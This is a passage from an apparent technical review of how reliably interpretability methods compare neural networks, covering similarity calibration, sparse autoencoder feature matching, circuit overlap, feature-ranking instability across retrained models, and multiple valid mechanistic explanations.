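Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and report the highest. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 12, there are 288 scores, and the highest will be above average even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the procedure, including picking the highest score, on shuffled inputs. If s is the highest real score and c is a threshold that the highest shuffled score rarely exceeds, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

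Shi and colleagues found that, because the chance level of CKA differs between layers, the threshold c depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if another pair has the highest real score. Suppose a small model has s = 0.40 and c = 0.10, and a large one has s = 0.45 and c = 0.30 because one of its layers varies in many dimensions. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.21. Calibration therefore makes the large model look less aligned, although its best layer pair has the higher score and may have a low chance level.

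They tested this on four families of language models, using the average rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with each of 17 vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the highest CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. The calibration procedure can therefore produce the contrast that led to the Aristotelian hypothesis.

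This does not show that global convergence is real. The calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, but two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, normalising the activity differently changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

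Networks trained alike have the same width and depth, which removes the largest source of these distortions. A layer's effective dimension can still vary between seeds, so a study of retrained networks should report the chance level for each pair.

### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

A representation often mixes many signals in the same neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the sum when active.

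Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compare two dictionaries by computing the absolute cosine similarity between every feature in one and every feature in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A pair counts as a match if its similarity exceeds 0.7.

The measured overlap between two dictionaries depends heavily on the matching rule. A loose score counts every feature that has any counterpart with similarity above 0.7, even if several features share the same counterpart. A stricter score pairs features once by the direction they write and once by the direction they respond to, and counts a feature only if the two pairings agree and both similarities are above 0.7. For dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits with different seeds, one setting gave 48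 per cent by the loose score and under 2 per cent by the strict one.

Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. The chance level for a best match is higher. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.18. A match above 0.7 is practically impossible if the directions are random, but real dictionaries may resemble each other more than random ones do because the activity they describe is concentrated in certain directions.

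Matching doesn't measure how often a feature is active or how much the model's output depends on it. It can also miss a shared meaning that two dictionaries divide differently. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for "near the filling station", and another has separate, perpendicular features for two equally important parts of that signal. The single feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each part, just enough for a match with one of them. With three such parts, the cosines drop to 0.58 and nothing matches, although the three features together reproduce the original exactly. Because matching uses the absolute value of the cosine, two features that push the activity in opposite directions also count as a match.

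The method also requires both dictionaries to describe the same network. In two networks trained from different seeds, the same direction can represent different things, so a researcher must either align the two representations first or compare features by which inputs activate them.

### Overlap of circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces one behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is indirect object identification, in which a language model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, calls a circuit faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when the activity outside the circuit is replaced with activity from a similar prompt that has a different correct answer.

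Researchers usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections, or *edges*. The index expected by chance depends on how many edges there are to choose from. Two unrelated circuits with a and b edges out of N share ab/N edges on average. For two circuits of 100 edges out of 32,491, this is about 0.3 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.0015. If the index is instead 0.3, the circuits share about 46 edges, since 46/(200 − 46) ≈ 0.3. This index is about 200 times the chance level, so it is strong evidence that the circuits are related, although the same index would be mediocre for two short lists of taxi inputs.

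The total N depends partly on how edges are defined. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2, a small language model, by treating the input to all the attention heads in a layer as one endpoint. Giving every head separate endpoints for its query, key and value, the three quantities it computes from its input, raises the total to 32,491. With 2,041 edges, two random sets of 100 share about five, and a Jaccard index of 0.3 is only 12 times the value expected by chance. Two studies of one model can therefore report the same index even though the overlap exceeds chance by very different amounts, because they count edges differently.

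Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat. A circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some edges may belong to many circuits because almost any task depends on them. Circuits for unrelated behaviours in the same model would be a stricter baseline.

A difference in size between two circuits also lowers their Jaccard index. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, two methods in Senthil Kumar's study returned circuits of 453 and 240 edges. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their index would be only 0.53. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit would give 1 in that case. Low overlap doesn't prove that either circuit is wrong, because several faithful circuits may describe the same behaviour even in an unchanged model, as Senthil Kumar notes.

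The index doesn't measure what the edges do, so it counts two heads with the same function as different if they are in different places. This is a serious problem for retrained networks because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in layer 5 of one network need not correspond to head 3 in layer 5 of another. Two networks could carry out the same computation in differently numbered heads and have an index near chance. Matching the heads first would help, but as with the two warehouse robots, the chance level must then be calculated with the same matching step.

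### Testing for a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026) tests whether two networks carry out the same procedure. The test uses no numbering and does not require anyone to describe the procedure.

They treat a circuit as a graph of numerical variables that reproduces the model's output on a task. An *interpretation* is usually a simpler graph, whose variables may be symbols such as "the sorted list". To be a faithful interpretation of the circuit, it must meet these conditions:

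- Each of its variables corresponds to a group of variables in the circuit and follows from their values.
- Changing the circuit and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and making the corresponding change in the interpretation.
- Its output differs from the circuit's by no more than a chosen amount, η, on the inputs of the task.

The second condition excludes a description that gives the right answers by a different computation. A network *implements* an interpretation if the interpretation is faithful to the network, and two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

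Nobody can list all those networks, so the test, called *Congruity*, uses samples:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour. The variants should all keep the original interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Measure how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into another, in both directions. Score 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the other network, and 0 otherwise.
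3. Do the same with the roles of the two networks reversed.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 n times, add up the scores to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be equally likely to be closer to the other network or to its own sibling. Each score is then like a coin toss, and both s/n and the result are close to 1. If the interpretations differ clearly, every comparison scores 1, so s/n is 2 and the result is 0.

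Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates, and produced 100 networks of various sizes for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It also reflected how closely two procedures were related, averaging 0.43 between different procedures that sort but 0.01 between one that sorts and one that does not.

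The second trial used indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models in which earlier research had found different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

The third trial compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech. The score over all predictions was 0.48. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and no different from the overall score for articles and prepositions. This fits the idea that grammar alone is largely enough to predict closing brackets and full stops. But no one knows the correct answer here, so the trial illustrates a use of the test more than it confirms that the test works.

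The trial with known procedures is the best evidence for the method, since networks of different sizes scored high only when they shared a procedure. High scores elsewhere need more caution, because if the distance measure were pure noise, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way and Congruity would be 1, the top of its scale. A convincing study has to show that the same measure, on the same task, gives low scores for networks known to work differently, as the trial with GPT-2 and Pythia did.

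Whether two explanations differ also depends on their level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if one may choose the level freely, any two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation, because both can be described as a single step from input to output. In the earlier example, one taxi plans its route and the other looks up each action in a table. At the coarsest level, both map states to actions, so they are equivalent if they always choose the same action in the same state. At the level of search and look-up, they differ. At the level of single neurons, even two taxis that use the same table would usually differ.

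In congruity, the alterations allowed in the first step set this level. If the researcher allows only changes to a few idle components, the variants stay close to the original and the test compares fine details. If the researcher allows any change that preserves the output, a taxi that plans would count as a variant of one that uses a table.

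## Proofs and exhaustive searches on whether an explanation can be unique

When two explanations disagree by these measures, one of them may be wrong, or several different explanations may be equally correct, in which case no better method would make them agree. There is a proof that no single ranking of features can fit every model that training produces. For the mechanisms inside very small networks, researchers have listed the candidate explanations and counted how many pass the usual tests.

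### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- It is *faithful* if it never places one feature above another that the model scores higher.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model, however often one retrains.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose one training run of a credit model gives income a higher score than debt, and another does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is not faithful to the second, which scores debt higher. Putting debt first would be unfaithful to the first model, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

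The paper's own definition of faithfulness is stricter and requires the higher-scoring feature to come first, so even a tie is unfaithful. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability conflict, and the proof doesn't use completeness. Reporting ties lets an explanation be both faithful and stable only under the weaker definition above.

The proof does not depend on correlation or accuracy, so it holds even if the second model is too inaccurate to use. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if ordinary training produces good models with opposite rankings.

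### When good models rank features in opposite orders

Suppose an engine has two identical thermometers, and a model relies more on the first. Swapping the model's two temperature inputs gives an equally accurate model, because the thermometers are interchangeable in the data. The swap also exchanges the inputs' importance scores, so the two models rank the thermometers in opposite orders. If the training procedure treats both inputs alike and their scores are never exactly equal, each order occurs half the time.

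Caraker and colleagues argue informally for the condition about exact ties but don't fully prove it. Training must also involve randomness. Their gradient-boosted trees were identical for every seed when each tree used all the rows and columns of the data.

Few pairs of features are as interchangeable as the thermometers, but correlation makes it possible to exchange the roles of features that differ somewhat. Suppose a target equals 1.1X₁ + 0.9X₂ plus noise with variance 1, where both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Exchanging the two weights adds 0.08(1 − ρ) to the squared error. That is 8 per cent of the minimum error if the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.8 per cent if ρ = 0.9. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the exchanged model is in the Rashomon set only in the correlated case.

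Simulations with boosted trees showed the same pattern. When the two features' weights differed by 0.2, retraining never reversed their order at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.95 either order was equally likely. The exact threshold is uncertain, because for a correlation of 0.9 the paper reports a reversal rate of 48 per cent in one table and 0 in another.

Correlation between features is neither necessary nor sufficient for models to rank them in opposite orders. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, trained five types of model on simulated credit scores with four independent inputs. Two of the inputs had true importance scores of 24 and 25, and two of the five models put them in the wrong order. In a set of 32,581 loans, some features had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs because one feature in each pair was clearly more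 important.

The theorem also assumes that the attribution scores describe the models accurately. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences in scores reflect differences between models. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of house prices and one of wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15 per cent of the best. According to SHAP, the top feature differed in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons between two of these models. If such a difference is real, each model should react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. This did not happen in 76 per cent of the disagreements on house prices and 66 per cent of those on wine.

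Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations of equally good models often come from the explanation method. But the test measures sensitivity, while SHAP measures contributions, so failing it does not prove that the SHAP scores were wrong. Still, opposite rankings can overstate how differently two models work.

### How large and how common the effect is

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. If two features have correlation ρ, the one that the first tree happens to use can absorb the signal they share, leaving only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance to use. Caraker and colleagues derive from this that the first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

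The derivation assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that one split captures all of a feature's signal. The proof-checking software Lean confirmed that the ratio follows from the assumed split counts, but it cannot confirm that real trees behave that way. The measured ratios of split counts were much lower at high correlations:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One split per tree | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 10 |
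|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.62 |

A single split captures at most 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this changes the formula to 1/(1 − 0.64ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 this gives about 2.1, close to the measured value for trees with one split. For deeper trees the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, so the original formula describes them poorly.

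Lasso regression sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, where the trees are independent, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Two forests can still rank the features in opposite orders, but with many trees the features' scores are almost equal.

To find out how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

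A dataset counts towards the 68 per cent if it has one unstable pair, even if neither feature matters much, so the figure is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify. The researchers call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true minority share is just 10 per cent. But a pair with a true share of 5 per cent, which should not count, has a 7.5 per cent chance of qualifying. With ten such pairs, the chance that at least one qualifies would be 54 per cent if the pairs were independent. The 68 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

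### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. If one model scores two features 0.6 and 0.2 and another scores them 0.2 and 0.6, both average 0.4, and DASH reports a tie.

In practice, two features' average scores are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers use a statistical test. Let D be the average difference between the two features' scores, s the standard deviation of that difference across models, and M the number of models. They report a tie if D√M/s is below 1.96.

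To keep the chance of a reversed order at 5 per cent, M, the number of models averaged, must be about 2.71(s/D)². If D is half of s, 11 models are enough. For two closely related measurements of tumour size, D was only 0.15 of s, so about 120 models are needed. Averages of 25 models still disagreed about this pair 30 per cent of the time. With averages of 50 models, the disagreement fell to zero, although the researchers' formula predicts about 14 per cent. They had trained only 50 models in total, so every average may have used the same 50 models.

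A tie therefore depends partly on the available compute, because the test misses real differences when there are few models and detects even trivial ones when there are enough.

The greater drawback is that an average describes a family of models. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, each model clearly relied more on one feature, so the tie produced by averaging is true of neither. Caraker and colleagues reply that the lost information would have changed with the next seed anyway, which is a good reply if the question is what the data support. Li similarly distinguishes explaining a fitted model from explaining the population behind the data, and argues that we can learn about the population from a feature that recurs across all near-optimal models.

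This reply is weaker when someone wants to know why a particular model refused them a loan. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling such applicants that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main factors. But that statement would describe 25 models, at most one of which made the decision. For debugging a deployed model, they also recommend reporting that model's own scores, with a warning that the ranking is unstable.

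### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) proposed a more cautious remedy in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does. They also leave out any feature that has a positive score in some of these models and a negative one in others. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unordered.

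One test used five networks trained on simulated data in which X₁ and X₂ played identical roles, X₃ had a smaller effect and X₄ had none. For one input, the average SHAP scores were 4.65 for X₂, 3.90 for X₁, 2.23 for X₃ and −0.15 for X₄. The average and four of the five networks ranked X₂ above X₁, even though the two variables had identical roles. The fifth network had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to discount it.

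The partial order puts X₁ and X₂ above X₃, leaves X₁ and X₂ unordered and drops X₄. DASH might also have avoided the mistake. If the two scores varied independently across the networks, its test statistic would be about 1.7, which is below the threshold for ranking them.

The same rule gives a fairly informative result for taxi policies 15, 41 and 1, ignoring signs, which their rankings do not include. All three rankings put "episode finished" first and "passenger on board" fifth. They agree on the order of 37 of the 45 pairs of inputs, compared with about 11 expected for three random rankings. But for any two of fuel, the taxi's x-coordinate and its y-coordinate, not all three rankings agree on the order.

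Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in the partial order also holds in the averaged ranking if the averaged models all belong to the Rashomon set. The reverse is not true, as X₁ and X₂ show. If a deployed model is in the set, every relation in the partial order also holds for that model, although the partial order may leave out much of what matters. An averaged ranking can include relations that are false for the deployed model.

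Adding models also affects the two remedies differently. It makes averages more decisive, but it can only remove relations from a partial order, never add them, because a single model that contradicts a relation is enough to remove it. The tolerance for error therefore matters a great deal. If it is too small, the set omits reasonable models, and if it is too large, almost no relations remain.

In one example, the researchers fitted models to the risk scores that the COMPAS system gives defendants. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant with a 54-year-old white defendant whose score was lower. The best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. Among models with a loss up to 2 per cent higher, some gave race a negative contribution, but age was always the most important factor. These models used seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137, so the result is weak evidence of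 how COMPAS itself works.

Some types of model make it possible to check every model in the set. For linear regression with squared error, the good models form an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives the highest and lowest values of any attribution within it. Laberge and colleagues extend this to additive models and kernel ridge regression, and use a conservative approximation for random forests. They have no comparable method for neural networks.

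### Counting the mechanisms in a small network

The same network can have more than one explanation of its mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to examine every circuit in it.

They tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what each neuron computes. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results.

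| Question | Criterion | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | Run on its own, the circuit gives the correct output for all the test data | 85 circuits |
| What does a circuit compute? | Each neuron's activity is consistent with a logic gate applied to its inputs | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Interchange test | Both of the two candidates |
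| Where is the algorithm? | Interchange test | 159 placements, counting both algorithms |

The *interchange test* runs the network on one input, records the activity of some neurons and pastes it into a run on another input. It also makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. To pass, the algorithm must give the same output as the network for every pair of inputs.

Some of this variety is superficial. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that pass the interchange test. One is "at least one input, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped at two neurons. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The four formulas therefore amount to one algorithm, with or without that check.

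Some of the circuit interpretations are also near-duplicates. Suppose a neuron receives two signals, "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". The second signal can't be 1 while the first is 0, so the gates "first signal" and "first or second signal" give the same result in every case that can occur. The count still includes them as two separate interpretations.

For one circuit in that network, the researchers print all 24 interpretations. Only six remain if we group together those that assign the same 0s and 1s to every neuron for all four inputs. These six differ in substance. For example, one neuron has three levels of activity, so it can mean "not both" or "neither" depending on where one draws the line between 0 and 1. The published counts are therefore higher than the number of distinct explanations, but the conclusion that the explanation is not unique still holds.

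As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This is evidence that the problem is not limited to XOR, although those layers were only three neurons wide.

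### Stricter tests, simplicity and usefulness

The test for circuits is lenient because it removes the rest of the network without checking whether the removed parts mattered. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity or show that each part it omits has no effect. This would rule out a circuit that ignores neurons the full network uses. They did not repeat the count under this rule, so it is unclear how many explanations would meet it.

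Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues object that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the example of the four formulas, preferring the simplest removes the redundant check and leaves one algorithm. But either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can compute "at least one input", and both placements are equally simple. The simplest explanation may also be wrong, since a trained network can contain redundant steps.

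One can also accept several explanations, provided that they predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Li gives this idea a formal version for explanations of data, the *Rashomon explanation set*. An explanation E belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

- its distance from the true explanation is at most θ;
- a prediction model that receives E as an input has an error within θ of the best possible.

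An imperfect explanation can be useful. In one test, the language model GPT-4o predicted simulated credit scores with a typical error of 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation that contained 10 per cent noise, and 0.81 with the correct one.

Li's definition still assumes a single true explanation, which is usually unknown. The proof that the set is not empty also assumes that an explanation far from the truth cannot lead to near-optimal predictions. That would be hard to defend for mechanistic explanations, since incompatible explanations of the XOR network all reproduced its outputs perfectly.

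Accepting several explanations works best when they all give the same answer to the question being asked. Any of them will do for predicting the XOR network's output, but they differ on which neuron computes "at least one input", which matters to an engineer who wants to remove that neuron. The engineer could also apply the rule behind partial orders here, relying on what all the surviving explanations share and running a further experiment where they differ.

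### Which results apply to agents

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which models learn from examples with known answers. The proof that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete applies to agents without modification, because it requires only two models with opposite rankings. Taxi policies 15 and 41 are such a pair, since policy 15 ranks the taxi's x-coordinate above its y-coordinate and policy 41 does the reverse.

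The argument about when such pairs exist is harder to transfer. Two identical sensors on a robot are interchangeable, like the two thermometers, but the taxi's coordinates are interchangeable only if the map is symmetric about its diagonal and the new policy also swaps its north-south moves with its east-west ones. Correlations between an agent's inputs can also depend on how it behaves. If a taxi always refuels at the same point in its route, its fuel level and location will be correlated, but they may not be if it refuels at random. The formula for boosted trees and the figure of 68 per cent provide no estimate for neural policies.

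Averaging scores across agents can also mix different behaviours. If one taxi refuels early and another late, their average score for fuel combines the two. The average is easier to interpret if all the policies behave alike. Without a way to search all good neural policies, a researcher has to base a partial order on a sample, and the next policy trained could overturn a relation on which all the earlier ones agreed.

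The criteria that Méloux and colleagues tested refer only to a network's inputs, activity and outputs, so they aren't specific to supervised learning. A policy network could have many valid circuits for the same reasons. An agent has to act correctly in far more situations than the four possible inputs to an XOR gate, which should rule out some candidate circuits, as training on several gates did. But policy networks are also much larger than the XOR networks, and larger networks had many more explanations in the experiments.

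## Repeated explanations of one unchanged model

A method can give different explanations of the same unchanged model when the random seed, the sample of inputs or the analyst's settings change. Researchers comparing different models therefore need to measure this variation, called the noise floor, because the method alone could produce a difference no larger than that.

The run that measures this noise floor must vary everything that varied in the original comparison. If the researcher explained each policy from its own recorded trips, a second run on the same trips would underestimate the floor, because it would leave out the variation from sampling new trips. The experiments below vary the software's seed, the sample of inputs or the analyst's settings. They test language models, text-embedding models and image classifiers, not agents.

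### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts from its own random weights, so two of them can describe the same network differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They matched features by the strict rule, which checks both the direction a feature writes and the direction it responds to.

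For Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, two dictionaries of 131,000 features had 30 per cent of their features in common. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 features had 42 per cent in common. The overlap is far above chance, but more than half of each dictionary depended on the seed. Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart gave almost the same shares, so the pairing method does not explain the mismatch.

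With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1 per cent would have gone unmatched. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

A sensible description does not show that a feature appears in both dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose had software describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. One description, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, although the feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

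### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (June 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to recur. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, differing only in the seed, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature's *reappearance probability* is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They classed 52 per cent of features as stable (a probability of at least 0.95) and 10 per cent as unstable (at most 0.05). The average probability was 0.75, which is higher than the Pythia figure, but the dictionaries were half the size and the matching rule compared only the directions that features write.

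The reconstruction and GPT-2's prediction of the next word depended mostly on the stable features. Both got clearly worse when the researchers removed some stable features from the reconstructed activity, but barely changed when they instead removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often, but removing four times as many more than made up for this. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions and 11 per cent of those of stable features.

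An unstable feature can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activity from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Many different sets of directions can describe the points of a plane, so an autoencoder can represent them without finding the original 20. The 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25, although the runs recovered much of their plane.

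The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. This is weaker evidence than the recovery of a plane, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of any variation. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run, which did almost as well on other runs. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

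With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To compare two models, a researcher could use only their stable features or compare the subspaces that groups of features span.

### Larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published match rates for three dictionary sizes in October 2026. They used Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and compared two seeds at each size:

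| Features in the dictionary | Active per text | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that match falls as the dictionary grows, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but the number of matched features rises 38-fold. Part of the last drop may be due to the number of active features, which also doubled. In GPT-2, doubling the active features from 32 to 64 at a constant dictionary size raised the unstable share from 5 to 10 per cent. Each row comes from a single pair of seeds.

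Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a network builds its representations from a fixed stock of *atomic features*, using only a few for each input. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary recovers the most common atomic features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. Small dictionaries would then agree because they contain mostly common features. The theory also predicts that the features of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones. For Gemini, 73 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

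The proof guarantees much less than this. If the frequency of atomic features falls with the square of their rank, the number it guarantees grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. About half of the features in the dictionary of 32,768 lacked a match in at least one of the two larger dictionaries. In the theory, these features are mixtures that a large enough dictionary would separate, but the match rates fit equally well with a network that has a definite set of common features and no single correct way to divide up the rest.

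### Circuits from new samples and settings

A typical circuit search scores every edge in the network by how much the output changes when the activity along that edge is replaced with activity from an altered prompt. It averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Exact scores require a separate run for each edge, so most studies estimate them from gradients. A common method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original.

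In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the resulting circuits vary. GPT-2's task was to continue a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. They obtained 330 circuits by varying the sample of prompts and several settings at once. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, though the paper's list of the most frequent edges has just 4 above that level.

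The searches selected edges from the same small region of the network, but different sets of edges within it. Even with only 50 edges each, 330 random circuits would have used about 13,000 different edges.

To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers kept the settings fixed and redrew the prompts 100 times from the same dataset, allowing repeats. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. With newly generated prompts the average was 0.79, so 0.56 may overstate how much the circuits would differ if a second researcher used fresh data.

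The average also combines circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour with circuits that don't. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, all the circuits were identical, and their output differed from the full model's on 8 per cent of prompts. For the same task in two versions of Llama 3.2, the index was 0.66 to 0.69, but the circuits' output differed from the model's on at least 75 per cent of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about whether a good explanation would be unique.

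Some of the variation is real, because an edge's effect differs between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half of its mean. With gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. Averaging over prompts should remove much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. An error of that size would rarely displace an edge with a high score, but it can easily swap edges close to the cutoff, just as noise reorders features with nearly equal attributions.

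Changing the settings can have a larger effect. For the year task in one Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit differed from the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts. Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability does not prove that several explanations are correct, since some of it might disappear with more data or better estimates.

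### What analysts would conclude

Different circuits could still lead to the same conclusion. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, with the technical documentation required by the European Union's AI Act in mind. The study combined options for seven kinds of analytic choice, all taken from published software, to find circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is.

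Mahale uses three scores:

- *Circuit instability* is one minus the Jaccard index of two circuits' edges.
- The *claim flip rate* is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims. If six of ten analyses lead to one claim and four to another, 24 of the 45 pairs differ, so the rate is 0.53.
- *Cohen's kappa* measures whether two circuits get the same prompts right, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), so 0 means no more agreement than chance.

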